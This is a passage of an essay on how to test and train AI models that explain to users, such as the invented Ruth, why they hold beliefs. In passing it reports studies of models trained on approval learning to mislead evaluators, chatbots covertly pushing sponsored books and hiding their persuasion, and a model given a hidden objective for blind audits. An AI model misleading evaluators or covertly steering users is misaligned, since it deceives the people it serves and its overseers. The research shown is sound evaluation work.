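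An assistant can't run an experiment on Ruth before it replies. But researchers can test the assistant on people when they already know something about what caused those people's beliefs, much as a laboratory checks a thermometer against known temperatures before using it.

### Dated records

The simplest check is to compare the account with a dated record of what the person thought and read. Researchers could collect people's old messages, diaries and survey answers, hide some of them from the assistant, and see whether its account fits the hidden part. If the account attributes a man's opposition to nuclear power to a 2024 documentary, but he was already complaining about reactors in 2022, the account is wrong about what first led him to that belief.

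Records can rule out a cause much more easily than they can confirm one, because many things happen before any change of mind. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that matches shifts in the prices of prediction contracts to earlier news. In one convincing match, an article about the Bank of Japan weighing a rate rise appeared just before the price of a contract on such a rise went from 0.69 to 0.84. But the system also gave an article that reported flat trading in the cryptocurrency Ethereum a score of 0.75 as the cause of a fall in an Ethereum contract. It often used the same article to explain moves in other Ethereum contracts, whether they rose or fell. An assistant could similarly treat Ruth's childhood as a cause because it is on the right subject and came first.

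Records also miss whatever left no trace, such as conversations in a shared flat. Wang would usually treat an account based only on records as a hypothesis, unless some outside event made it possible to distinguish between the possible causes. For example, some colleges assign roommates at random. If students assigned to live with an anti-nuclear campaigner were more likely to oppose reactors years later, that would be good evidence that roommates can have this effect, though it wouldn't identify which students had changed their minds because of their roommate.

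### Choices between options

Claims about how much each consideration counts need a different test. Researchers can have someone make many choices, estimate from those choices how much weight the person gives each attribute, and compare the weights with the assistant's account. Morris and colleagues estimated weights this way from people's choices of homes and films.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested language models' explanations of their own choices. The models chose between drugs, public policies or pieces of software that differed on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers fitted weights for the attributes to one set of choices and used them to predict another. The predictions were right 80 percent of the time, but the models named the same attribute as the weights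 picked out only 61 percent of the time. So choices can be quite predictable even when the stated reasons for them are often wrong.

In some of the mismatches, two attributes may have mattered almost equally. Fitted weights are also estimates, so Freedman and Toni checked them in one case by hiding an attribute or making it equal for both options. In another check, they replaced one drug attribute with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the label's border. The models named it in at most 0.3 percent of choices. That is reassuring, but a label border is easy to dismiss, so a harder test would use an attribute that sounds important but isn't.

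If Ruth chose between a hundred energy plans, her choices could show that the assistant was wrong to give waste its own sentence. They couldn't show what first turned her against reactors, or detect an influence, such as dread, that the plans don't list. She might also care less about accident risk in an invented plan than in a real one for her own county.

### Removing the supposed cause

An assistant that says waste helps sustain Ruth's opposition is in effect predicting that solving the waste problem would soften it. Researchers can test this prediction by asking people to imagine the change, as Graham and Coppock did, or by giving a random half of them credible news that a permanent repository has opened and comparing the two halves.

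Models are not yet good at this kind of prediction. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in Britain rated their views on three topics, including a basic income and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three online comments on each. Six models then tried to predict each person's new opinion and rank the comments by how convincing that person would find them. All six failed at the ranking. They also predicted that people would change their opinions more often, but by less, than they actually did. Knowing someone's demographics and personality made no consistent difference to the predictions, but knowing their original opinion was essential. A test of explanations should therefore record what people think before they see anything that might change their minds.

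News of a repository could also make Ruth trust the nuclear industry more, which might soften her opposition even if waste had never mattered to her. One remedy is to give another group good news about the industry that has nothing to do with waste.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, shows why such controls matter. Language models chose between candidates, such as films, based on short profiles, then named what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. In one case, the missing detail was the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence mentioning it, the model switched to that film, but adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

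However, only one of three versions of the experiment showed a clearly larger effect from adding the missing fact to the rejected option than from adding an irrelevant sentence. In another version, an irrelevant sentence changed more choices when Rastogi added it to the option the model had criticised than when he added it to one the model had never mentioned. The scoring also needed checking, because an early rule mistook the option a model had just rejected for its choice in 17 percent of the responses that could be checked, and would have produced six significant results instead of four.

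The test can also miss real causes, since Ruth might have two reasons that are each enough to keep her opposed. But asking people whether an explanation looks right is no substitute. In Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg's *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read a model's step-by-step reasoning about simple maths problems and had to say which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if removed. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

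### Changing the person or the belief

A quicker test needs no information about real causes. Researchers replace Ruth's transcript with one from someone else who opposes nuclear power, and see whether the assistant's account of Ruth's opinion changes. If it still talks about imposed burdens and nuclear waste, it probably wasn't using anything Ruth said. They can also keep Ruth's transcript and tell the assistant that she supports nuclear power. If the assistant now uses her childhood near Three Mile Island to explain her support just as confidently, it is fitting her history to whichever opinion it is given.

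The same event can push different people in opposite directions, so using it to explain both opinions isn't always a mistake. But the stated confidence can show when it is. Suppose an assistant tells 100 opponents and 100 supporters from Ruth's town that there is an 80 percent chance that the accident caused their view. If it is right about both groups, then 160 of the 200 would hold the opposite opinion if the accident hadn't happened, and hardly any event has an effect that large.

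The effect of a small change is easier to interpret than that of a whole new transcript. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tests AI judges by showing them the same two summaries under four conditions: with correct labels for the kind of system that wrote each one, with those labels reversed, with uninformative labels, and with no labels. Any consistent difference in the judges' explanations across these conditions must come from the labels. Researchers could likewise change "Harrisburg" to "Omaha" in what Ruth wrote and leave the rest alone.

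These swaps show whether an account depends on evidence about the person, not whether it is true. An assistant could tell a different false story about each person. It could also give everyone the same explanation and usually be right, if most people hold the belief for the same reason.

### Planting a cause

Researchers can test whether accounts are true by planting a cause, as Nisbett and Wilson did with word pairs. Suppose researchers randomly assign half of a large group to read an article arguing for a permanent underground store for nuclear waste. A week later, 60 percent of the readers and 40 percent of the non-readers favour the store. Because the readers were chosen at random, the difference means that the article raised support by about 20 percentage points.

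Some of the readers who favour the store would have favoured it anyway, just as some of the students who learned the word pairs would have said "Tide" without them. The table divides 100 people by what they would think with and without the article, in the two most extreme cases that fit the results.

| What they would think | The article turns nobody against | The article turns as many as possible against |
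|---|---|---|
| In favour either way | 40 | 0 |
| In favour only if they read it | 20 | 60 |
| In favour only if they don't read it | 0 | 40 |
| Against either way | 40 | 0 |

If the article turns nobody against the store, 20 of the 60 readers in favour hold that view because of it, or one third. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this share the probability of necessity and give the general formula:

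share = (support among readers − support among non-readers) ÷ support among readers = (0.60 − 0.40) ÷ 0.60 = 1/3

One third is the minimum share if we drop the assumption that nobody turned against the store. If the article put off 10 people in every 100, it must have won over 30 to produce the same totals, which makes the share one half. In the extreme case, shown in the last column, the share is 100%. Courts have sometimes blamed an exposure for an illness if it more than doubled the risk, which guarantees a share above one half. The article multiplied support by only 1.5, so it wouldn't pass that test.

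Knowing more about people beforehand can narrow the range. Suppose half of them opposed the store at first and half favoured it. Among the original opponents, 40 percent of readers and no non-readers end up in favour. Among the original supporters, 80 percent end up in favour whether they read the article or not. All the converted opponents then hold their new view because of the article, while between zero and a quarter of the original supporters who read it and end up in favour do so because of it. This narrows the overall share to between one third and one half. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites a study of 192 people with breast cancer in which taking patients' characteristics into account lowered the upper limit on a related share from 23.7 to 16.8 percent.

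Tests with planted causes are also limited, because the influences are mostly recent and brief. Researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up near a damaged reactor, for example. An assistant that correctly explains how an article changed people's opinions last week might still be very bad at explaining opinions they formed decades ago.

### Scoring a stated probability

If Ruth reads the article and ends up in favour of the store, nobody can observe what she would have thought without reading it. So if the assistant says there is a 70 percent chance that the article changed her mind, nobody can confirm that figure from her case alone.

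Researchers can check these probabilities across many people. If the article turned nobody against the store, the assistant's probabilities for the readers in favour should average about one third. The averages should also be right within groups the researchers defined before the experiment. For people who used to oppose the store, the average should be close to 100 percent, and for those who already favoured it, close to zero.

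A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the article was the cause, 0 if it wasn't). Lower scores are better. The truth about each person is unknown, but if an assistant gives everyone in a group the same probability, the share of people the article affected is enough to calculate its score. Giving every reader in favour a probability of 90 percent scores 0.54, while giving them all one third scores 0.22. Giving the former opponents 100 percent and the rest zero scores a perfect 0.

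Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they check predictions of how much a treatment will help each patient. According to *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022), a common check is to group patients by predicted benefit and compare the prediction with the observed difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients in each group. *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2022) proposes a single measure of the mismatch, and *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025) offers a method for yes-or-no outcomes in randomised experiments.

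This check requires the assistant to estimate the article's effect on each person before anyone reads it. If researchers grouped readers by what the assistant said afterwards, they would have no matching groups of non-readers for comparison. The check therefore tests whether an assistant can tell who is open to an influence, and the explanations it gives later need a separate test.

### An article that changes nothing

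An assistant could name the article whenever a user mentioned having read it. It would then identify the real cause for nearly everyone the article had affected, but be wrong about the readers it had not affected. Researchers can detect this by giving another random group an article on the same subject that has no effect on opinions, since any explanation that names that article as the cause is false.

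The most useful result is how often the assistant names the article for people it affected, minus how often it does so for people who mention the article but were not affected. Researchers can't pick out the affected readers one by one, but they can estimate both rates. Suppose every conversation includes a list of what the person has recently read, so that all readers mention their article. The assistant names the effective article for 50 percent of its readers who favour the store, and the ineffective one for 40 percent of its readers who do. If the effective article turned nobody against the store, and the assistant treats its unaffected readers like readers of the ineffective one, then:

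50% = (1/3 × rate for affected readers) + (2/3 × 40%)

The assistant names the article for 70 percent of affected readers and wrongly names it for 40 percent of unaffected readers, a difference of 30 points. Its omission rate is 30 percent, the share of affected readers for whom it misses the article. An assistant that named any article a user had read might name it for 90 percent of both groups, and the difference would be zero.

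The ineffective article has to be as memorable and relevant as the real one, or the assistant could tell them apart without knowing anything about the reader. It also has to leave every reader's opinion unchanged. An average effect of zero doesn't prove that, because the article could persuade some people and push others equally far the other way. One solution is to have people read it just after they give their final opinion, so it can't have influenced that opinion. The conversation would then have to leave out when they read it.

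### Comparisons the test needs

A 30-point difference for the assistant means little until researchers know how participants and a human observer do on the same task. Participants should explain their own opinions before they see any other account. If their explanations also score 30, the assistant may only be repeating what they told it. The observer, paid for accuracy, should read the same conversation and then explain the participant's opinions.

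A third comparison is with a model told only that someone favours the store. It should choose from the same list of possible causes, including both articles, and its score shows how well general knowledge alone can identify causes. Wang's second requirement adds a model whose only goal is to write the most convincing account. If people prefer its accounts but it scores close to zero, that would be good evidence that their preference is a poor guide to whether an account is true.

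A study by Sabour and colleagues gives some evidence of how well people might detect influences on their own decisions. The researchers asked participants for feedback after a chatbot had helped them with financial decisions. Nobody who had used a neutral chatbot mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13 and 29 percent of those who had used two manipulative ones. False suspicions were therefore rare, but most people who had used a manipulative chatbot didn't mention a hidden motive. More of them might have done so if the researchers had asked about it directly.

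### The closest studies so far

No published study appears to have scored an assistant's explanations of people's beliefs against a cause that researchers had planted. The nearest is a shopping study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book from a large catalogue. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot only showed sponsored books first, 26.8 percent of people picked one, compared with 61.2 percent when it also tried to persuade them.

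Tian and Pearl's formula implies that at least 56 percent of the people who picked a sponsored book after persuasion would otherwise have picked an unsponsored one. They make up at least 34 percent of everyone in the group, but only 22 percent of the group said they had noticed any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, it was less persuasive (40.7 percent picked a sponsored book), and fewer than 15 percent noticed any bias.

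Researchers could turn this into a test of explanations simply by asking each person why they chose their book and then having a second assistant explain the choice. In some cases they could give the assistant the whole conversation with the first chatbot, which might let it spot the sales talk that the person missed. In others they could give it only the person's own description, which would put it in the usual position of an assistant that hears about an opinion long after the person was influenced.

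Velez and colleagues also used random assignment to plant an influence on a political opinion. But they let it come up naturally, and after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it. They had to add an economics story and suggested topics to the app to raise that to 60 percent. A test of explanations would do better to make sure everyone reads the article.

### Blinding, sample size and ethics

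Whoever judges whether an account names the article shouldn't know which article each person read, because hindsight can seriously bias the judgment. When Su and colleagues' auditor knew the answers, it found evidence far more often for correct predictions than for wrong ones, but the difference vanished when it didn't know them. Requiring an exact quotation for each claim prevented invented evidence but not this bias. Anthropic has also used blinding to test methods for inspecting AI models. It trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four teams investigated the model without knowing what it was.

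The planted influence also has to be strong. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap between 50 and 40 percent in the example, researchers would need about 384 readers of each article who favour the store. Since not everyone ends up in favour, they would have to recruit about 640 readers for the effective article and 960 for the other. Salvi and colleagues aimed for 400 people per group, enough to detect a 10-point difference in what people chose.

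The test becomes impractical when the influence is weak. If the article raised support from 40 to only 41 percent, it would account for the opinion of 2.4 percent of the readers in favour. That increase is about the effect of Velez and colleagues' covert arguments. The same assistant would name the effective article only 0.7 percentage points more often than the ineffective one, and researchers would need about 70,000 readers in favour of the store for each article to detect this difference. The effect of one openly persuasive conversation, about 21 points, would be large enough for the test to be practical.

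That creates an ethical problem, because the influences that work best in the test are also those that change people's minds most. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and told them afterwards which books were sponsored. Telling them lowered the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar by about 5 percentage points, but most of those who had kept it still did, so telling people about an influence doesn't necessarily undo it. Researchers should therefore plant accurate arguments on questions where little is at stake, and offer the other side's case afterwards.

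Researchers may not need to hide as much as expected. When Salvi and colleagues warned people in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books, 55.5 percent still chose one, which was not a statistically significant drop. More specific warnings can spoil the experiment. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talking to a manipulative chatbot moved 15.3 points towards the belief it was promoting, but only 3.3 points if the screen exposed its tactics. Giving people a general warning before they agree to take part, and the details at the end, would probably respect them more than full deception without ruining the test.

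Participants shouldn't see the assistant's account of their opinion until the researchers have finished measuring that opinion, because a false account could influence it. If the researchers show participants the account afterward, they should say at the same time that they can't tell whether it is true.

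## What an assistant should say when asked

Nobody has yet run the tests that would show how far to trust these accounts, but people like Ruth are already asking for them. Given the few facts she has told it, the assistant could reply with a confident story:

> You oppose nuclear power because you grew up near Three Mile Island, and a child doesn't forget something like that. It's also why you can't accept new plants while there is nowhere safe to put their waste.

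It could refuse:

> I can't see your past or your thoughts, so I can't tell you why you believe this. You are the best judge of your own reasons.

It could offer several hypotheses, with the evidence for each:

> Your home town may have influenced you, but the accident happened before you were born, so it could only have affected you through what people said later. You may fear another accident or distrust the companies, as many opponents do, though you haven't mentioned either. Someone you knew may have persuaded you, but I can't tell from what you've written.

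Or it could ask about events before it suggests anything:

> I can't tell yet. When do you first remember telling anyone that you were against nuclear power? Who were you living with or seeing a lot of around then, and did any of them have strong views on it, for or against?

In Ruth's history, she first turned against reactors because of a flatmate's meetings, and she remains opposed out of dread, distrust and a dislike of imposed burdens. The table shows how the replies score against those four causes, with every statement hedged with "may" counted as a claim.

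| Reply | False attributions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Confident story | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Refusal | None | 4 of 4 |
| Several hypotheses | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Questions first | None | 4 of 4, until she answers |

The story is the worst of these. The assistant could have caught one of its mistakes, since Ruth's age shows that she can't remember the accident. The story does give her something definite to reject, but people leave false accounts of themselves unchallenged too often for that to be much of an advantage.

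The refusal represents the evidence accurately but doesn't help Ruth understand her change of mind. Its second sentence, which tells her that she is the authority, is also misleading, since she may know little more than a stranger about what changed her mind. It encourages her to trust the first explanation that occurs to her.

The hypotheses score well partly because Ruth is an invented user and the list happens to suit her. A real assistant could easily list four causes that played no part. Letting Ruth see how little evidence there is for each one helps more reliably. But she may just pick the one she likes best, and mentioning the accident may affect what she later remembers.

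Asking first avoids that risk. The questions are about people and events, which Ruth is likely to remember better than influences, and, as in a guided interview, none of them asks why. Answering takes some effort, and she may remember nothing useful. The questions also aren't perfectly neutral. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that asking people about their preferences helps to shape those preferences. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the odds are the same. "Who were you living with?" is much less loaded than "Were you frightened as a child?", but it still points Ruth towards people and away from, say, books.

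I think the assistant should ask first and offer hypotheses once Ruth has answered. If she mentions the flatmate, it could continue:

> Your opposition seems most likely to have started with those meetings, though you may already have leaned that way. Something else could be keeping you opposed now. If a permanent store for the waste opened next year, do you think you'd object any less?

If she doesn't want to answer questions, the hypotheses are the next best thing.

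### The case for a useful fiction

So far I have assumed that a false account would leave Ruth worse off than a true one or none at all. Bortolotti's work on everyday confabulation gives some reason to doubt this. She grants that an invented explanation can lead to further mistakes. A shopper who says she chose the brightest stockings may go on believing that identical pairs differ. But the shopper doesn't know that the stockings' position influenced her, so she has no better explanation to give. Bortolotti argues that having an invented explanation, rather than none, can help her see herself as a competent person whose choices make sense together.

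Unlike the shopper, an assistant can check its explanation against what Ruth wrote, find that her home town is its only evidence for the childhood story, and tell her so.

In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that invented reasons can be useful. People often act from habit, instinct or social norms, then work out what beliefs and desires would have made the action reasonable, and adopt them. Cushman calls this a useful fiction. No such reasoning produced the action, but habits, instincts and norms often carry information that the person has never put into words. Someone whose family never picked wild mushrooms might decide that they avoided them because some are deadly. It is true and worth knowing that some are deadly, even if nobody in the family had ever thought it through.

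Ruth's dread might carry information of this kind, perhaps about how bad a rare accident could be. If so, she could turn it into an argument about accidents and check whether it is sound. The waste argument wouldn't help her do this, because it isn't about what she dreads. Cushman's defence works best for reasons close to the real influences, and an assistant that doesn't know those influences can't tell which reasons are close to them.

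Giving a reason can also be a commitment. The philosopher Victoria McGeer has argued that when people say what they think or want, they partly commit themselves to living up to it. If Ruth tells her friends that she opposes reactors because of the waste, they can fairly expect her to reconsider when a good repository opens. Her statement might be worth making even if the waste isn't why she came to oppose reactors. But Ruth should make that commitment herself. An assistant that tells her "you oppose nuclear power because of the waste" makes it for her and presents it as a fact.

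The assistant can offer most of these benefits without claiming anything about her history:

> One argument against new nuclear plants is that the United States still has no permanent store for the waste from its existing ones. I don't know whether that's why you hold your view. Do you find it convincing?

This gives Ruth an argument that she can test, use in a debate or adopt as her own.

But Ruth may get less from an argument she could use than from being told why she holds her belief. Bortolotti doubts that better-grounded explanations would support people's sense of themselves as easily as invented ones do. Ruth may also forget the disclaimer and remember the argument as her reason. Warnings did little to make writers more careful in Röttger and colleagues' study, so I have more hope for the question at the end, which at least gets her to consider the argument on its merits.

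### Explaining a belief and judging it

Even a correct explanation of why Ruth holds her opinion can mislead her if she treats it as a judgment of whether the opinion is true. C. S. Lewis complained in the 1940s about people who explain why their opponents hold a view without first showing that it is wrong. He invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, whose father argues that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Ezekiel's mother replies that he only says so because he is a man. Even if she is right about why he says it, his claim about triangles is true. Likewise, a childhood near Harrisburg has no bearing on whether reactors are safe. An engineer may support nuclear power mainly because she works at a plant, but that doesn't make the plant dangerous.

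The origin of a belief can still be a good reason to look at it again. The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, where most of his contemporaries accepted a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and those that are true because of how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen thought he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. This troubled him because the Harvard students had also heard good arguments.

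Ruth could have the same worry about her flatmate. If the meetings would have turned her against reactors whether or not reactors were safe, her opposition is no evidence about their safety. But the engineering and accident records are just as informative as before. She has a reason to read them, but not yet to change sides.

Explanations of this kind can also be condescending, because they treat an opinion as a symptom instead of something to argue with. Explaining Ruth's view is more acceptable because she asked. If she had argued that reactors were unsafe and the assistant had replied by talking about her childhood, she could fairly have complained. One check is whether the assistant would explain a supporter's view in the same terms. It also shouldn't leave out dread to spare her feelings if she has given it evidence that dread affects her view. It can say that whether she is right about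 reactors is a separate question, and offer to go through the evidence on their safety.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

The companies that make ChatGPT and Claude publish guidance on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers honesty, uncertainty and the handling of opinions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified what assistants should do about false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their limits. Both changes are relevant when a user asks an assistant to explain their beliefs. For example, if Ruth asked "why am I so afraid of reactors?", her question would rest on a false premise if she isn't afraid of them.

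Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long description of the character the company wants Claude to have. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target. Neither company claims that its models always behave as intended.

Both companies rule out white lies, so neither would allow a comforting story that the assistant believed to be false. Claude's constitution goes further and forbids creating false impressions through "selective emphasis". That would rule out an answer that dwelt on the waste argument and left out dread to please Ruth. The constitution does allow Claude to be kind in choosing what to emphasise. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness and they ask whether they could have done something differently, Claude can point out that things are clearer in hindsight, but it shouldn't necessarily tell them that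 nothing could have been done.

OpenAI says that questions about subjective experiences, private information and "historical counterfactuals" may have no definitive answer. Ruth's question involves all three: what she feels about reactors, what happened in her flat, and what she would think now if she had never gone to the meetings. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident correct answer, a hedged correct answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

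This ranking puts the refusal above the confident story, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should guess. Suppose a hedged guess about Ruth's childhood has a 30 percent chance of being right. If a correct guess earns 1 point, a mistake loses 1 and no answer scores 0, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the assistant shouldn't guess. If a hedged mistake loses only 0.2 points, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.14 = 0.16 on average, so it should. Both sets of numbers fit OpenAI's ranking. OpenAI also wants the assistant to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, so Ruth would normally read "it might be" and have to work out how likely that is.

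The guidance on autonomy favours asking questions. OpenAI calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity" and bars the assistant from steering people towards an agenda of its own. In one of its examples, a user asks whether to break up with someone. The recommended reply leaves the decision to the user and asks when their feelings started to change and what was happening at the time. The assistant might ask Ruth something similar. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to encourage independent thinking, partly because it talks to so many people that a small nudge could affect society. Giving every opponent from Harrisburg the same story about their childhood would be such a nudge.

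But OpenAI also tells the assistant that it should usually attempt an answer while asking for more information, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. Following this guidance would favour giving Ruth hypotheses and questions together. Whether that is wise depends on how easily a wrong hypothesis changes what she remembers or believes about herself, which nobody has measured for explanations like these.

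Both companies are cautious about guessing what is in a user's mind. OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant rarely fully knows a user's intent, values or context, and Askell and Carlsmith warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. This advice is about interpreting requests, so it would help the assistant decide whether Ruth wants a history of her opinion or arguments for a debate, but it would help much less in deciding whether to tell her that she is driven by fear.

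Askell and Carlsmith also distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know don't directly express the speaker's own views. Claude can write a persuasive essay without lying, and it can likewise offer Ruth a rationale if it makes clear that it is only a rationale. It can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice of tarot.

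I don't think "why do I think this?" works in the same way, as a request for the sort of plausible story people often tell about themselves, though someone could argue that it does. Ruth probably wants to know what really happened, and nothing in a fluent answer would alert her that she had received something else. But this depends on what people mean when they ask, which the tarot example doesn't settle.

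## How to train for accuracy

OpenAI and Anthropic can write down how they want an assistant to answer Ruth, but the assistant will answer that way only if its training rewards such answers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, each answer gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. For training to produce accurate accounts of why people hold their beliefs, the score has to depend on whether the account is true.

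### Why approval is the wrong reward

The user's own rating is the easiest score to collect. But people who didn't notice that the photograph they chose had been swapped for another defended a choice they had never made, so users will probably give many false accounts good ratings. Training on those ratings would reward the accounts people like best, whether or not they are true. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because it would only measure more precisely what users like.

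*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that, on questions with checkable answers, models trained on a reward that approximated human judgment learned to persuade evaluators even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models got more answers right, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On reading questions, these models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". A company that trained its assistant to explain people's beliefs accurately might likewise find that users liked the answers less.

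Training a model to be kind can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when users stated a belief. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' long-term well-being, describes people in delusional episodes who took a chatbot's ordinary supportive language as confirmation of their beliefs. Ruth is in no such danger, but "that makes sense, given where you grew up" could have a similar but milder effect on her.

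### Rewarding good predictions

A score can come from what people do instead of what they like. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on choices between gambles. One problem offered $27 for certain, or a 90 percent chance of $25 and a 10 percent chance of $92. For each of 13,102 problems, the model wrote 12 answers, each with some reasoning and then a prediction of how many people would choose each option. The main reward was:

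reward = 1 − |predicted share − actual share|

If 71 percent of people chose the second gamble and the model predicted 60 percent, its answer scored 0.89. Training made answers that scored above the average of the 12 more likely, along with the reasoning in them.

On 1,462 new problems, training cut the model's average squared error from 0.0694 to 0.0148, so its typical error fell from about 26 percentage points to 12. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce the observed shares without reasoning, did just as well (0.0144). The reasoning therefore didn't make the predictions more accurate, and its value depends on whether it explains anything.

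The reasoning affected the predictions. When Zhu and colleagues gave the trained model's reasoning to the untrained model, the untrained model's error dropped to 0.0212. When they gave the untrained model's reasoning to the trained model, the trained model's error rose to 0.0695. Some of this effect may come from copying, because the reasoning sometimes stated a prediction and the researchers removed only the formatted prediction at the end.

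The reasoning also changed with the data. When the researchers replaced the human choices with artificial ones that always favoured the higher average payoff, the model concentrated on calculating averages. When they used random numbers, it predicted 50 percent for everything and its reasoning turned into gibberish in several languages.

They also invented a population that preferred gambles with fewer possible outcomes, whatever the payoffs. The model learned to predict this population's choices almost perfectly, with a reward of about 0.97 out of 1. Yet dislike of complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the reasons it gave, by GPT-4.1's count, so the model still named several false causes more often than the true one. Zhu and colleagues suspect that it kept giving the usual psychological reasons because its instructions still described the task as explaining human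 choices.

The reward also depends on predictions about groups, so it can't check an explanation of one person's choice. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 50 choose the second gamble for its higher average payoff and 21 choose it for the chance of winning $92. In another town of 100, those two numbers are reversed. A model that predicts 71 percent earns the full reward in both towns, even if it explains every choice by the average payoff and so is wrong about 21 people in the first town and 50 in the second.

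*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to explaining individuals. It trained models to list a person's possible goals from their actions in a simulated home, with a probability for each goal. The reward was higher for goals that would make the observed actions likely, so the training data didn't need to include the real goals. For example, if the person picks up a second plate, goals that need two plates become more probable.

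This works for plates because different goals lead to different actions. But Ruth's remark about towns fits the accident and a friend's influence equally well, so both explanations would earn the same reward. In the household experiments, a language model estimated how likely the actions were under each goal. If a language model estimated how likely Ruth's words were under each cause, explanations would in effect be graded by how well they matched its assumptions about people from Harrisburg.

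### Learning to report known weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) could check models' explanations of their choices against known answers. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between flats, and gave each character random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned to choose as the characters would from 50 examples per character, without seeing the weights. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute and compared their answers with the weights implied by their choices.

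| Correlation between reported weights and weights revealed by choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, which had not seen the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models that had learned the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same models after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

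For the third row, the models were trained on correct reports for half the characters and tested on the other half. For the last two rows, they chose on behalf of 100 new characters based on their existing assumptions about them, and the training still made their reports more accurate. This is encouraging, but every task was a choice between two options that differed on five attributes.

An assistant that explains people's beliefs could learn from the same kind of answer key. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't do well by guessing what most people want in a flat. Training on reports that researchers know to be correct also avoids the weakness in Zhu and colleagues' reward, because it penalizes a false explanation even when the prediction is good.

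But GPT-4o was describing its own choices, and the weights it had learned were somewhere in the network that answered the question, though Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that it found them by introspection. Ruth's weights are not in the assistant's network. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) suggests that this difference could matter a great deal. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as whether it had changed its answer to please a user. Given one conversation with such behaviour and one without, it could tell which was which about 91 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored only 68 and 65 percent.

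Outside models may be at less of a disadvantage than that comparison suggests, because another one scored 83 percent just by reading the conversations, without the special training. The researchers could also build an answer key by editing a prompt, running the model again and seeing whether its behaviour changed. That isn't possible for people, because we can't rerun Ruth's twenties with a different flatmate.

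### Learning how much the evidence supports

An answer key can also teach an assistant the wrong lesson if it contains facts the assistant couldn't have known. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) shows this with simulated travellers who have hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted. After five rounds, a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right 81 percent of the time, while Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, was right 37 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

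Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma to imitate an oracle that always recommended the right flight, and another to imitate the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds. The first reached 61 percent accuracy and the second 76 percent. The researchers had expected the second to do better because the program's guesses reflect the evidence available at each stage, while the oracle gives the right answer before there is any evidence for it.

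Suppose an article changed someone's mind, but nothing in the conversation shows it. Training an assistant to answer "it was the article" would teach it to guess. It would learn more from being trained to estimate how likely each possible cause is, given the conversation, even though that answer is less definite.

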